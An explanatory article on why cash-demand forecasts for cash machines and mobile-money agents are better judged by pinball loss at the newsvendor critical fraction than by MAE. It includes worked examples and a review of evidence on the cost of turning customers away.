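# Choosing between error measures for cash-demand forecasts when shortfalls cost more than surpluses

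## Why shortfalls and surpluses need different weights

Cash-demand forecasts estimate how much cash people will withdraw from a machine, bank branch or agent over a coming period, usually a day or a week. Commercial banks use them to decide how many banknotes to load into their cash machines, and central banks use them to stock the branches that supply the commercial banks. Mobile-money agents, the shopkeepers who pay out cash against balances that customers hold on their phones, make the same estimate when deciding how much to keep in the till. All of them must commit the cash before they know how much people will ask for.

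When demand exceeds the cash in a machine, the difference is a *shortfall*. The machine runs out (a *cash-out*), and customers leave without their money, some of them perhaps for good. When demand is lower than the stock, the difference is a *surplus*, which mainly costs the interest the cash could have earned elsewhere. A shortfall of 1,000 therefore tends to cost much more than a surplus of 1,000. But the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the error regardless of direction, gives both the same weight, as do most common error measures. A bank that chooses between forecasts by MAE can end up with the more expensive one. An old result about inventory shows how much more expensive it is and what to measure instead.

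The result goes back to Edgeworth's *The mathematical theory of banking*, which considers a bank that cannot predict its depositors' withdrawals. He read the paper to the British Association in September 1886, and the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* printed it in March 1888. Ivan Sergienko, an analyst at Scotiabank, summarises it in Corinium's *Mathematical Theory of Banking* (2018). The bank divides its deposits between cash, short-term investments at a low rate and long-term investments at a high one. If the cash runs out, it can sell investments at a loss, which is larger for the long-term ones. According to Sergienko, Edgeworth did not fully solve the problem, but his numerical examples showed that average withdrawals are a poor guide to how much cash to hold.

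*Operational Research* (2023), a review of that discipline, traces the *newsvendor problem* to this paper and credits Kenneth Arrow and colleagues with the general formulation in 1951. The name comes from a newspaper seller who must buy the day's copies in the morning and cannot sell the leftovers the next day. *The Newsvendor Problem* (Porteus, 2008) lists three conditions for the problem: the amount needed is random, someone must decide how much to have on hand before finding out, and that person knows the economic consequences of having too much and too little. A cash machine between two refills meets the first two. The third is less certain, because the bank has no direct record of what it loses when a customer walks away without cash and must estimate that loss separately. We assume for now that it has done so.

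### One more banknote

Let $h$ be the *surplus cost*, the cost of one unit of cash left over at the end of the period, and $p$ the *shortage cost*, the cost of one unit of demand that the machine could not meet. If the bank loads $Q$ and customers ask for $D$, it pays

$$h \cdot \max(Q-D,\,0) + p \cdot \max(D-Q,\,0).$$

The two terms are never both positive. *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (Rossi, Prestwich and colleagues, 2012) starts from this cost and examines how its expected value changes when the stock grows by one unit. The same step works for a cash machine, with one banknote as the unit. The machine already holds $Q$ notes, and the bank is considering adding another.

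- If demand turns out to be $Q$ or less, the extra note stays in the machine and costs $h$. The probability of this is $F(Q)$, where $F$ is the distribution function of demand.
- If demand turns out to be more than $Q$, the extra note goes to a customer who would have gone without, and the bank saves $p$. The probability of this is $1-F(Q)$.

So the extra note changes the expected cost by

$$h\,F(Q) - p\,\bigl(1-F(Q)\bigr).$$

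As long as this is negative, the note is worth adding. Each further note is a little less likely to find a customer than the one before, so once the expression has risen to zero it never becomes negative again, and the bank can stop there. Setting it to zero gives

$$F(Q^*) = \frac{p}{p+h}.$$

The right-hand side is the *critical fraction*: the shortage cost divided by the sum of the two costs. The best load is the amount that demand will stay below with exactly that probability, in other words a quantile of demand. (Since banknotes come in whole numbers, the bank strictly wants the smallest load at which $F$ reaches the critical fraction.)

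In this example, a machine's demand over one period follows a normal distribution with mean 100,000 and standard deviation 20,000. Each unit of shortfall costs 9 and each unit of surplus costs 1. With 100,000 in the machine, the chance that customers will want the next unit is one half, so adding it saves 4.5 on average and costs 0.5. At 120,000, one standard deviation above average demand, the chance is about 16%, and adding a unit is still worthwhile because the expected saving is 1.43 and the expected cost is 0.84. The expected saving and cost are equal at about 125,600, where the probability of meeting all demand reaches the critical fraction of 9/10. At 130,000, the next unit would save 0.60 on average and cost 0.93.

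Only the ratio of the costs matters for the choice of load, so doubling both leaves the critical fraction unchanged. In the newspaper example that Sergienko uses, a copy costs \$0.30 and sells for \$1.00, so a missed sale costs \$0.70, an unsold copy costs \$0.30, and the seller should aim for the 0.7 quantile. *Neural Multi-Quantile Forecasting for Optimal Inventory Management* (2021) generalizes this to cases where leftovers can have some resale value and a missed sale can carry a penalty on top of the lost margin. Cash differs from newspapers most in resale value, because a banknote that nobody withdraws keeps its full value. The bank loses only the return on it, which is also how *Empowering cash managers to achieve cost savings by improving predictive accuracy* (2016) defines the holding cost of a company's idle balance. Because the surplus cost is so small, even a modest shortage cost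 pushes the critical fraction close to 1.

The shortfall and surplus costs have to cover the same period, and how close the critical fraction is to 1 depends on that period. Suppose, for illustration, that money earns 5% a year and that refusing a withdrawal of 100 loses the bank a fee of 1. If the bank refills the machine weekly, 100 left over for the week costs about 0.096 in interest, and the critical fraction is 1/1.096, or 0.91. With daily refills, the interest is about 0.014 and the critical fraction is 0.986. If the bank mistakenly used the yearly interest of 5 with the fee of 1, it would get 0.17 and load far less than the machine pays out on an average day.

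### Pinball loss

An error measure that respects the two costs now takes very little work to build. The *pinball loss* at level $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, charges $\alpha$ for each unit of shortfall and $1-\alpha$ for each unit of surplus:

$$L_\alpha(Q,D) = \alpha \cdot \max(D-Q,\,0) + (1-\alpha)\cdot\max(Q-D,\,0).$$

Put the critical fraction in for $\alpha$. Then $\alpha = p/(p+h)$ and $1-\alpha = h/(p+h)$, and the whole expression becomes

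$$L_\alpha(Q,D) = \frac{p\cdot\max(D-Q,\,0) + h\cdot\max(Q-D,\,0)}{p+h}.$$

At the critical fraction, the pinball loss equals the bank's actual cost divided by a constant, which is 10 in the example. If the machine holds 125,000 and customers want 130,000, the shortfall of 5,000 gives a pinball loss of 4,500 and a cost of 45,000. If they want 105,000, the surplus of 20,000 gives a pinball loss of 2,000 and a cost of 20,000. Because every cost is divided by the same constant, the forecast with the lower pinball loss also has the lower cost.

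When the two costs are equal, $\alpha$ is one half and the pinball loss is half the absolute error. MAE is therefore a special case, the correct measure for a bank that loses as much by turning away a customer who wants 100 as by leaving 100 in the machine overnight, and probably few banks, if any, fit that description.

The identity depends on costs rising linearly, so that the last unit of a shortfall costs as much as the first. It does not account for a flat penalty for each cash-out, regardless of the size of the shortfall, or for the loss of a customer who tolerates one empty machine but changes banks after the third.

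### Which forecast each measure rewards

A forecaster who knows the whole distribution of demand still has to pick one number from it to make a *point forecast*. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that no such number is best in itself. It is best under some particular measure, and the measure decides which feature of the distribution the forecaster should report:

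| Measure | Forecast with the lowest average score |
|---|---|
| Squared error | the mean |
| Absolute error | the median |
| Pinball loss at level α | the α-quantile |

The last two rows follow from the banknote argument. Absolute error sets $p$ equal to $h$, so the forecaster should add notes until demand is as likely to fall below the total as above it, which happens at the median. With squared error, the added penalty for moving the forecast slightly further from the outcome grows in proportion to the error. The best forecast is therefore the mean, where errors above and below cancel on average.

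Gneiting calls a measure *consistent* for a quantity, such as the mean or a quantile, if reporting that quantity gives the lowest expected score. Whoever commissions the forecast must therefore either announce the measure beforehand or ask for a specific quantity and score it with a consistent measure. If they ask only for "the forecast" and pick a measure afterwards, the score depends partly on whether the forecaster guessed the measure correctly. Stephan Kolassa makes the same point in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), a commentary on M4, a large competition between forecasting methods. Businesses do not seem to follow this advice closely. In the 2007 survey that Gneiting tabulates, 36% of respondents used absolute error and 9% squared error, while 44% used absolute percentage error, which adds further distortions.

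For normal demand, the mean and the median are the same, so squared and absolute error lead to the same wrong load. For skewed demand, they differ. If nobody uses a village cash machine on six days out of ten, its median daily demand is zero, and forecasting zero every day minimises MAE. In the chapter *Error measures* of their textbook *Demand Forecasting for Executives and Professionals*, Kolassa, Bahman Rostami-Tabar and Enno Siemsen warn that choosing a forecast by MAE can produce a systematic bias, especially when demand is intermittent.

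An example in the same chapter shows how MAE ignores the direction of errors. Demand alternates between 10 and 12. One forecast is always 11, so it is right on average and has an MAE of 1. Another follows the alternation but is always 0.5 too low, so its MAE is 0.5. According to the textbook, which forecast is better depends on which leads to better decisions. If each unit of shortfall costs 9 and each unit of surplus costs 1, the first forecast costs 5 per period on average and the second costs 4.5, so the one with the lower MAE is slightly cheaper. Shifting the second forecast up by 1 makes it always 0.5 too high, which leaves its MAE at 0.5 but cuts its cost from 4.5 to 0.5.

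In a more troubling example, Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset, most of them small and a few very large, and compared three forecasters. The "statistician" knew the process that generated the data and forecast the true mean for each day. The "optimist" forecast 5 every day, and the "pessimist" forecast 0.05. The average value was about 1, so the pessimist was in effect forecasting zero. The statistician had by far the lowest squared error, but the pessimist had the lowest absolute error, at 0.96 compared with 0.97 for the statistician and 4.35 for the optimist.

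Gneiting's published averages are enough to estimate what these errors would cost, though he does not do so himself. If we treat the asset values as demand for cash and the forecasts as the amounts loaded, the pessimist's errors are nearly all shortfalls, the optimist's are nearly all surpluses, and the statistician's are evenly divided. When a shortfall costs nine times as much as a surplus of the same size, the average daily cost is roughly 8.6 for the pessimist, 4.9 for the statistician and 5.7 for the optimist. The pessimist has the lowest MAE but the highest cost, and the optimist costs much less despite an MAE more than four times as high. A statistician who loaded the 0.9 quantile for each day would have the lowest cost, about 3.4.

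Unequal weights alone do not guarantee the forecast that minimises cost. A bank could keep squared error and weight squared shortfalls nine times as heavily as squared surpluses. Gneiting shows that the best forecast under such a measure is an *expectile*, which balances the average sizes of the two errors without directly accounting for how often each occurs. For the example machine, the 0.9 expectile is about 117,200, while the load that minimises cost is 125,600. Loading the expectile costs about 10% more than necessary.

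Many measures are consistent for a given quantile, including one that compares the logarithms of forecast and demand instead of the amounts. A perfect forecaster would give the same forecast under any of them, but the ranking of two imperfect forecasts can depend on which measure is used. Pinball loss is the one to use for cash because its average is proportional to the money lost through forecast errors.

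### What loading the average costs

The example machine makes it possible to compute all of this exactly. Consider a load that lies $z$ standard deviations above the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average shortfall is

$$\sigma\,\bigl[\varphi(z) - z\,(1-\Phi(z))\bigr],$$

where $\varphi$ is the density and $\Phi$ the distribution function of the standard normal. The average surplus is larger than the average shortfall by $z\sigma$, the distance between the load and the mean.

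Loading the mean, 100,000, gives $z=0$ and $\varphi(0)=0.3989$. The average shortfall is 20,000 × 0.3989 = 7,979, and the average surplus is the same. MAE is their sum, 15,958. The cost is 1 × 7,979 for the surplus plus 9 × 7,979 for the shortfall, or about 79,800.

At the 0.9 quantile, $z=1.2816$, so the load is 100,000 + 25,631 = 125,631. With $\varphi(1.2816)=0.1755$ and a 10% chance of a shortfall, the average shortfall is 20,000 × (0.1755 − 0.1282) = 947. The average surplus is 947 + 25,631 = 26,578. MAE is 27,525, and the cost is 26,578 + 9 × 947, or about 35,100.

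| | Load 100,000 | Load 125,631 |
|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall | 7,979 | 947 |
| Average surplus | 7,979 | 26,578 |
| MAE | 15,958 | 27,525 |
| Root mean squared error | 20,000 | 32,511 |
| Pinball loss at 0.9 | 7,979 | 3,510 |
| Cost | 79,788 | 35,100 |

The higher load has a 72% larger mean absolute error (MAE) than the lower load but costs 56% less. Root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error, also ranks the two loads in the wrong order.

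Symmetric measures can fairly be defended as a way to score the forecast rather than the load. On this view, the forecaster predicts mean demand, scores that prediction with squared error, and then adds a safety margin to set the load. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), the report on the winning entry in the VN2 retail ordering contest, describes a policy of this kind. The policy starts from a point forecast and adds a buffer of $z$ standard deviations, with $z$ taken from the critical fraction. When the two costs are equal, $z$ is zero, so there is no buffer.

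The defence is sound when errors are normal with a constant spread. The lowest achievable cost is then $(p+h)\,\varphi(z)\,\sigma$, or 1.755 times the standard deviation in the example. A method that cuts the standard deviation from 20,000 to 15,000 cuts the cost from 35,100 to about 26,300, so the method with the smaller squared error is also the cheaper one. But if demand is skewed, or varies more before a holiday than in an ordinary week, two methods with the same squared error can have quite different upper quantiles, and the bank loads the upper quantile. Pinball loss applied to the final load evaluates the forecast and the buffer together.

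The bank can only guess its shortage cost, but in the example, a guess that is wrong by a factor of two does far less harm than treating shortages and surpluses as equally costly. Suppose the true ratio of shortage cost to surplus cost is nine to one. If the bank believes it is nineteen to one, it will load the 0.95 quantile, about 132,900, and pay 37,100, which is 6% more than the minimum. If it believes the ratio is four to one, it will load the 0.8 quantile, about 116,800, and pay 39,200, or 12% more than the minimum. If it treats the two costs as equal, it will load the mean and pay 127% more than the minimum.

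### Service level, fill rate and lead time

Cash managers often set a target for availability instead of a cost, and two such targets go by similar names. The *service level* is the share of periods without a cash-out. The online study notes *Inventory Management* call it the cycle service level and describe it as the probability that a stockout will not occur. The *fill rate* is the share of the demanded cash that the machine pays out, so it reflects the size of each shortfall as well as how often shortfalls happen.

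The service level and the fill rate can differ widely. With 100,000 in the example machine, the service level is 50% but the fill rate is 92%, because the machine pays out most of the cash requested even on days when it runs out. With 125,631, the service level is 90% and the fill rate is 99.1%. The critical fraction, 0.9 in this example, is a target for the service level. A manager who mistook it for a target fill rate could reach it with about 96,200 in the machine, which is less than average demand. Expected costs would then be about 96,200 units, nearly three times the minimum.

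Cash takes time to arrive after the bank decides to send it, a delay we have ignored so far. This delay is called the *lead time*. *Optimal Replenishment Policies for Industrial Vending Machines* (2025) treats one day as reasonable for machines that dispense supplies at a customer's site, and the delay for cash is similar. A bank that refills regularly therefore sets an *order-up-to level*, which is the target for cash on hand plus cash already on its way. *Operational Research* calls this the base-stock level and gives the same formula as in the newsvendor problem, with demand during the lead time in place of demand in a single period. If deliveries come at fixed intervals, the stock also has to last until the next one arrives.

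The forecaster should therefore predict total demand over the whole period the stock must cover. Suppose the example machine's daily demand is independent from one day to the next, and the bank receives a delivery every day but must order it a day ahead. The stock then has to cover two days of demand, with a mean of 200,000 and a standard deviation of about 28,300, since high and low days partly offset each other. The 0.9 quantile of the two-day total is about 236,200. Doubling the one-day quantile gives about 251,300, which puts an extra 15,000 in the machine that earns nothing. The bank should score forecasts for this machine on two-day totals, because adding up good daily quantiles does not produce a good quantile for the total. The order-up-to formula also assumes that customers who find the machine empty return after the next delivery, so it is less suitable when they use another bank's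 machine instead.

Cash machines, like vending machines, also differ from the textbook problem in that they have limited room and each visit has a fixed cost regardless of how much the driver loads. A bank may therefore load more than the amount the critical fraction gives, to save a trip, or less, because the cassettes can't hold that much.

### Demand that the records miss

The calculations above also assume that the distribution of demand is known, but a bank has to estimate it from past withdrawals. High quantiles are harder to estimate than averages because few observations lie near them. With 50 independent days of data from the example machine, the standard error is about 2,800 for the average and roughly 4,800 for a 0.9 quantile read directly off the data. Rossi and colleagues object to methods that return a single best stock and a single expected cost from so little data. Their method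 computes a range of candidate stocks that contains the best one with a chosen level of confidence, along with upper and lower bounds on the cost of each.

Unrecorded demand may be the bigger difficulty for cash. A machine records what it paid out, but not how much more customers wanted after it ran out. Suppose the bank loads 100,000 every day and scores that forecast against recorded withdrawals. On the half of days when the machine runs out, the record shows 100,000 and the error appears to be zero. Because the data omit every shortfall, the measured MAE is 7,979, half its true value, and the measured cost is also 7,979, a tenth of the true 79,788. Switching to pinball loss does not help, because the 0.9 quantile of recorded withdrawals is exactly 100,000, and the bank would conclude that it had been loading the right amount.

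## Mobile-money agents: what turning customers away costs

A bank can look up the fee it loses when a cash machine runs empty, but the loss from a customer who never comes back is much harder to measure. Mobile-money agents are a good place to study that loss because they often turn people away and usually have competitors within a short walk. They also handle a lot of cash. Wanjiku (2026), in *Mobile money agents see record Sh430 billion drop in cash handled*, cites a central bank figure of about 7.5 trillion shillings for Kenya between January and November 2025.

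### Two stocks that turn into each other

An agent keeps banknotes and *e-float*, an electronic balance in the agent's own mobile-money account. When a customer makes a deposit, the agent takes the notes and sends e-float of the same value. When a customer makes a withdrawal, the agent receives e-float and pays out notes. Too many withdrawals empty the till, and too many deposits use up the e-float. (The trade also calls an ordinary withdrawal a "cash-out", which has nothing to do with a cash-out in the sense of an empty till.)

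An agent starts the day with 600 in notes and 400 in e-float. After paying three withdrawals of 200, the agent has 1,000 in e-float and no notes. The total is unchanged, but the agent has to refuse the next withdrawal. To keep paying withdrawals, the agent must *rebalance*, which means swapping e-float for notes at a bank branch or with a larger agent.

Because deposits refill the till, an agent can start the day with far fewer notes than customers will withdraw. The agent needs enough to cover the highest point that the running total of withdrawals minus deposits reaches during the day. If customers make ten withdrawals of 100 before noon and ten deposits of 100 after it, the agent needs 1,000 in notes that morning. If the withdrawals and deposits alternate, 100 is enough. The day's net demand is zero in both cases, so even a perfect forecast of it would not distinguish them.

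In *Bridges to Cash* (2010), Eijkman, Kendall and Mas examined six months of records from 20 shops in western Kenya that served M-PESA, Safaricom's mobile-money service. In the rural shops, withdrawals made up 90% of transaction value, so the need for notes was predictable and e-float piled up until the next morning's trip to the bank. In the urban shops, deposits and withdrawals roughly balanced over the day, but on almost 20% of days the shops in and around the city centre had to buy e-float at one point and sell it at another.

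Rebalancing is expensive for the smaller shops. Eijkman and colleagues put a shop's income at about \$0.10 per transaction, so a rural shop with 50 transactions a day earned about \$5. For the most distant shops, a round trip to fetch cash cost \$2 to \$3 and took an hour or more. *The Impact of Automated Loans on Mobile Money Agents* (Herbert and Toth, 2023) reports that 73% of surveyed agents in Myanmar had at least occasional trouble keeping enough of both cash and electronic money.

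### How much to hold, and when to send more

Balasubramanian, Drake and colleagues (2023), in *Mobile Money Operations*, treat the agent's problem as managing an inventory of two goods, notes and e-float, in which selling one produces the other. Separate newsvendor calculations for the two are therefore not quite adequate. On a day when both stocks would otherwise run out, an extra 100 in notes earns more than one commission, because the agent can pay it out for a withdrawal, receive e-float in return and use that to serve a depositor.

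Anthony and Balasubramanian (2015) describe a policy that sets how much cash and e-float an agent should start with. They list its inputs as past sales, the commission structure and the cost of capital. *Inventory Management for Mobile Money Agents in the Developing World* (Balasubramanian, Drake and Fearing, 2018) describes an earlier version of the model, which adds the losses from running out to the cost of the capital held in stock. These are the shortage cost and the surplus cost, applied to two linked stocks.

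The policy uses a shortcut formula because the exact solution takes a lot of computation. On simulated data, the shortcut captured 99.9998% of the best possible profit, but this only means that it solves the model well. The researchers also used more than 35 million real transactions from a mobile-money operator to estimate that agents who followed the recommendations could earn 15.4% more on average. This result is more interesting because it compares the policy with what agents actually did, but it is an estimate of what they would have earned if they had followed the advice.

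The policy also depends on recorded demand. Kiarie, Odongo and Bersudskaya point out in *Fitting the Pieces of the Liquidity Management Puzzle* that operators' systems log transactions that fail for lack of balance, but not customers whom the agent sends away without attempting a transaction. As with cash machines, the policy will then tend to recommend too little stock to the agents who run out most. If it counts only the lost commission as the loss from running out, it also leaves out the later business of customers who stay away afterwards.

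Makuvaza and Smit (2019), in *NFT Consult*, describe a simpler tool for use during the day. NFT Consult, a Ugandan staffing and data company, built a *float score* for super-agents, the wholesalers who supply ordinary agents with e-float. After each transaction, the software combines the agent's remaining balance with their average transaction over seven days. A low score means the agent may be unable to serve the next customer, and a dashboard shows the super-agent where to send more float. The company developed the score using 30,000 of the million records it had from four super-agents over two years.

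The simplest such score would be the balance divided by the average transaction. This has the same weakness as loading a cash machine with only enough cash for average demand. Suppose nine customers in ten want 20 and the tenth wants 220, so the average is 40. An agent with 60 left scores 1.5, which looks safe, but will refuse one customer in ten. And if new cash takes an hour to arrive, the agent has to serve an hour of customers with the remaining balance. Comparing the balance with a high quantile of demand over that hour would give a better warning.

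NFT Consult reports that users can raise revenue by almost 25%, but this is the company's own figure, and the case study describes no comparison group. A practical obstacle on the cash side is that operators can see an agent's e-float but not how much cash is in the till, which also changes as the shop buys and sells goods (Kiarie and Wright, 2017).

### Do refused customers stay away?

For Innovations for Poverty Action's *Measuring the True Cost of Digital Financial Services in Tanzania* (2025), local customers made 1,304 test visits to agents in 2023, attempting a 10,000-shilling transaction each time. In 19% of visits, the agent was present but the transaction failed. The most common reason was that the agent did not serve the customer's provider. Lack of cash or e-float was the second most common, so it caused at most half of the failures. In the older surveys that Kiarie and colleagues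 use, Tanzanian agents reported refusing up to 20% of daily transactions for lack of float.

Much of what the industry writes about the consequences of turning customers away is assertion. The United Nations Capital Development Fund's *Easing Access to Liquidity for Mobile Money Agents* (2017) states that refusals lead to low trust and fewer customers, but it is based on meetings with 331 Zambian agents, not with their customers. Kiarie and Wright describe a downward spiral in which customers lose trust and agents respond by investing less. Kiarie and colleagues add that customers learn to avoid agents who refuse them repeatedly. These writers know the business and their claims are plausible, but none of them measured how many customers leave.

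Balasubramanian and Drake (2015), in *Mobile Money*, did try to measure the effect on demand. They combined a survey of more than 4,400 agents in Kenya and Uganda with maps of population and competing agents, and found significantly lower demand at agents who ran out more often. Network failures had no such effect, which suggests that customers blame agents for running out but not for the network. Kiarie and colleagues report that some agents who are out of cash tell customers that the system is down. The same reasoning would explain this habit, since it shifts the blame to the operator and keeps the customer's goodwill toward the agent.

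It is less clear how strong this evidence is. A survey taken at one time cannot easily separate the effect of refusals on demand from the effect of demand on refusals. Busy agents run out more often, and Kiarie and colleagues report that in Kenya and Tanzania, agents who refuse transactions handle more transactions on average than agents who never refuse any. That bias works against the finding, which is somewhat reassuring. But in March 2015, two months after the paper's date, Anthony and Balasubramanian still described a comparison of stock-outs with system failures over time as future work.

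Eijkman and colleagues observed this more directly, though at only one shop. In October 2009, the company that managed Shop 786, in an urban market in Kisumu, suspended it for a week for failing to check customers' identity documents properly. The shop took a few weeks after reopening to regain its former volume. The researchers think customers had gone to other shops nearby. Since business recovered even after a week's closure, which is a bigger disruption than an afternoon without notes, the loss from running out of notes looks more temporary than permanent.

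Other evidence suggests that customers are fairly forgiving. In Innovations for Poverty Action's *Encouraging Consumers to Transact with New Mobile Money Agents in Tanzania*, the average share of successful visits ranges from 32% to 79% across markets, but many people use the same agent every time. They may have social ties to the agent, or may not know that others are more reliable. If they don't know, being refused and trying a nearby agent could show them. The test visits found an average of 14 other agents within 200 metres.

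Herbert and Toth indirectly tested whether being well stocked wins agents customers for good. In May 2019 a bank in Myanmar unexpectedly doubled the first loan it offered to agents. Herbert and Toth compared agents who borrowed in the month before the change with agents who borrowed in the month after. The larger loans raised transaction volumes at the bigger agents, but the gain faded within a couple of months, and smaller agents' volumes fell on average. This suggests that being well stocked doesn't win customers for good, but the loans ran for less than four months on average, so the extra stock may not have lasted either.

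### A catalogue that followed its customers for 13 months

*Measuring and Mitigating the Costs of Stockouts* (Anderson, Fitzsimons and Simester, 2006) contains the most detailed measurement of what stockouts cost. The researchers followed 22,921 customers who ordered from an American mail-order bedding catalogue during a five-week period, in which 21.9% of the items they asked for were out of stock. They recorded what happened to each order and what the same customers bought over the next 13 months.

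Anderson and colleagues varied what telephone staff told customers about a missing item, but they did not randomly assign stock-outs. A customer who orders more items is more likely to find one missing and is also more likely to order again, so a simple comparison wrongly suggested that stock-outs increase later profits. The busy agents in Kenya and Tanzania pose the same problem. To avoid it, the researchers controlled for how recently, how often and how much each customer had bought before. With these controls, a customer whose whole order was out of stock bought about 22% less afterwards than one who got everything. The effect was still present in the second half of the 13 months.

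One missing item cost the catalogue \$13.13 on the current order, partly because customers also cancelled other items, and \$9.56 in later profits, almost three quarters as much. Offering a discount to customers who agreed to wait made things worse. In the group with a 10% discount offer, customers with no stock-outs later ordered over 50% more than those whose items were all out of stock.

Anderson and colleagues then put the costs into the newsvendor formula. If a missing item costs only its profit margin, the best stock-out rate is 20%. Adding the full \$22.69 lowers it to 12.2%. This probably counts part of the loss twice, because the formula already includes the full \$28.72 margin on each missing item, and \$8.76 of the \$22.69 is lost profit on the same item. Without the overlap, the best rate is 14.4%. Even that may be too low, since only 32% of out-of-stock orders ended in cancellation.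 If \$22.69 is the entire cost of a stock-out, the best rate is 24%, slightly above the catalogue's actual rate. The equivalent mistake for cash would be to count a lost fee for every refused customer when some come back the next day and pay it.

They also estimate that a stock-out raises the probability of losing the customer altogether by about two percentage points. But in the table behind this estimate, customers who met a stock-out were more likely to remain (74.6% against 72.9% in the first row). Either someone swapped the column headings or the effect has the wrong sign.

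Bedding also differs greatly from cash, because the catalogue sold many items that customers could not get elsewhere, whereas one agent's banknotes are as good as another's. Earlier experiments with everyday goods, which Anderson and colleagues summarise, had mixed results. Detergent buyers went back to the leading brand after two weeks without it, but in a similar study with potato chips the brands' market shares did not recover. More recently, Boston College described a field experiment in which customers of the grocery-delivery company Instacart switched to plentiful items when warned about low stock. This shows that customers prefer reliable supply, but it does not measure how much a refusal costs. There seems to be no comparable experiment for cash.

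### Putting a price on a lost customer

What the agent or bank can do is build the shortage cost from its parts. Let $f$ be the fee lost on a refused withdrawal, $\delta$ the added chance that the customer leaves for good, $V$ the value of the customer's future business, and $w$ the amount the customer wanted. The shortage cost per unit of cash is then

$$p = \frac{f + \delta V}{w}.$$

The word "added" matters because some customers would have left anyway. Dividing by $w$ converts a loss per customer into a loss per unit of cash. That loss is higher for small withdrawals, because someone who wanted 20 is probably about as annoyed at being refused as someone who wanted 200.

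Suppose an outlet that restocks once a week runs out of cash and refuses 40 customers who each wanted 100. It earns a fee of 0.50 per withdrawal, so it loses 40 × 0.50 = 20 in fees. Each refusal also raises the chance that the customer leaves by 1 percentage point. If a customer is worth 300, the expected loss from departures is 40 × 0.01 × 300 = 120. The shortfall of 4,000 therefore costs 140, or 3.50 per 100. If idle cash costs 4% a year, holding an extra 100 for the week would cost about 0.08.

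Leaving 100 in the till for seven days costs 100 × 0.04 × 7/365, or about 0.077. If refusing a cash-out loses only the 0.50 fee, the critical fraction is 0.50/0.577, or 0.87. Including the lost customers raises the loss to 3.50 and the critical fraction to 3.50/3.577, or 0.98. A loss of 3.50 equals the cost of holding an extra 100 for about 45 weeks, while the fee alone would cover less than seven weeks.

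The table shows how the answer changes with the added chance of leaving, assuming weekly demand is normally distributed with mean 20,000 and standard deviation 4,000.

| Added chance of leaving | Shortage cost per 100 | Shortage cost ÷ surplus cost | Critical fraction | Best load | Cash-outs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 6.5 | 0.867 | 24,450 | 6.9 |
| 0.5% | 2.00 | 26 | 0.963 | 27,150 | 1.9 |
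| 1% | 3.50 | 46 | 0.979 | 28,100 | 1.1 |
| 2% | 6.50 | 85 | 0.988 | 29,070 | 0.6 |

Doubling the chance that a refused customer leaves, from 1% to 2%, nearly doubles the cost ratio but raises the best load by only 3%. An outlet that assumes 1% when the true figure is 2% pays about 4% more than the minimum. If the true figure is 1% and the outlet counts only the fee, it pays 77% more than the minimum. If it assumes 1% when refusals drive nobody away, it pays 29% more. So a rough guess at the loyalty effect is a good deal better than leaving it out, at least when a customer is worth as much as 300.

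The effect of turning customers away would be hard to estimate precisely. Suppose 10% of customers leave in an ordinary year and being refused raises that to 11%. A study would need roughly 15,000 customers who were refused, and as many who weren't, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Few agents will have that much data, though a large bank or operator might.

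You can choose between two forecasts without knowing exactly how much more a shortfall costs than a surplus. In the table, the load of 24,450 leaves an average shortfall of 268 and an average surplus of 4,717, while the load of 28,100 leaves 32 and 8,131. The higher load cuts the shortfall by 236 and adds 3,414 of surplus, so it is cheaper whenever a unit of shortfall costs more than 3,414/236, or about 14.5, times as much as a unit of surplus. In the example, a shortfall costs that much if being turned away adds just 0.2% to a customer's chance of leaving. Anyone confident that the true figure is higher can choose the higher load. The same calculation works for any two forecasts whose past shortfalls and surpluses are on record. You need a more exact level for pinball loss only when the break-even ratio falls within the range of believable cost ratios.

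Estimating the high quantile may be the larger source of error. A year of weekly records contains about one week above the 0.98 quantile, so the load of 28,100 depends almost entirely on the assumption that demand is normally distributed.

### Whose customer is it?

Valuing a customer at 300 is reasonable for a bank that also earns money on the customer's account and loans, but it looks far too high for an independent agent. Tanzanian customers surveyed by Innovations for Poverty Action made about 15 agent transactions in 90 days and typically used two agents, or about 30 transactions a year with each. At a fee of 0.50 per transaction, an agent earns 15 a year from a customer and would need 20 years to earn 300. If we count three years of fees instead, the customer is worth 45, the shortage cost falls to 0.95 per 100, and the critical fraction is 0.93.

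Small agents also pay more for idle cash. The loans in Myanmar carried 16% interest, which would raise the weekly surplus cost to 0.31 per 100 and lower the critical fraction to 0.76. Robbery adds to the cost of holding cash. Eijkman and colleagues report ten robberies in a year across a network of 106 shops. If each had emptied the till, the expected loss on extra cash would have been about 9% a year on top of the interest. So an agent who can restock only weekly and runs out every month may still be forecasting well. Daily restocking would cut the interest on leftover cash to a seventh and bring the critical fraction back to about 0.96, but the agent would have to pay for the trips.

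The operator loses little when a refused customer walks to the next agent, but a great deal when the customer gives up on mobile money, because it also earns fees on transfers between phones. If refusals do drive people away from the service, the operator will want agents to hold more cash than is in their own interest, and may have to help pay for it. Safaricom already offers its premium agents short-term loans over weekends and public holidays, according to Kiarie and Wright. A forecast that both parties use may therefore need two pinball levels, one for the agent's costs and one for the operator's.

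### The second empty till

The formula for $p$ assigns the same cost to every refusal, but customers may not react to every refusal in the same way. Anderson and colleagues describe two theoretical models of how people respond to stock-outs. In Hall and Porteus (2000), customers react only to their latest visit, while in Gaur and Park (2006), they remember every visit and update their expectations each time.

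Suppose a customer remembers past visits and expects an agent to refuse one visit in ten, about as firmly as if that estimate came from ten visits. The customer will switch to another agent once the expected refusal rate exceeds 20%. One refusal raises the rate to 2 in 11, or 18%, and the customer stays. A second refusal on the next visit raises it to 3 in 12, or 25%, and the customer leaves. But if ten successful visits come between the two refusals, the rate after the second is 3 in 22, or 14%, and the customer stays.

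Running out of cash twice in a row can therefore cost more than twice as much as running out once. In the example with 40 refused customers, suppose the added chance of leaving is 1% after the first refusal and another 3% after a second refusal straight afterwards. The first shortage costs 140. The second, if it affects the same people, costs 40 × (0.50 + 9.00), or 380. Using a cost of 3.50 per 100 both times would give a total of 280 instead of 520.

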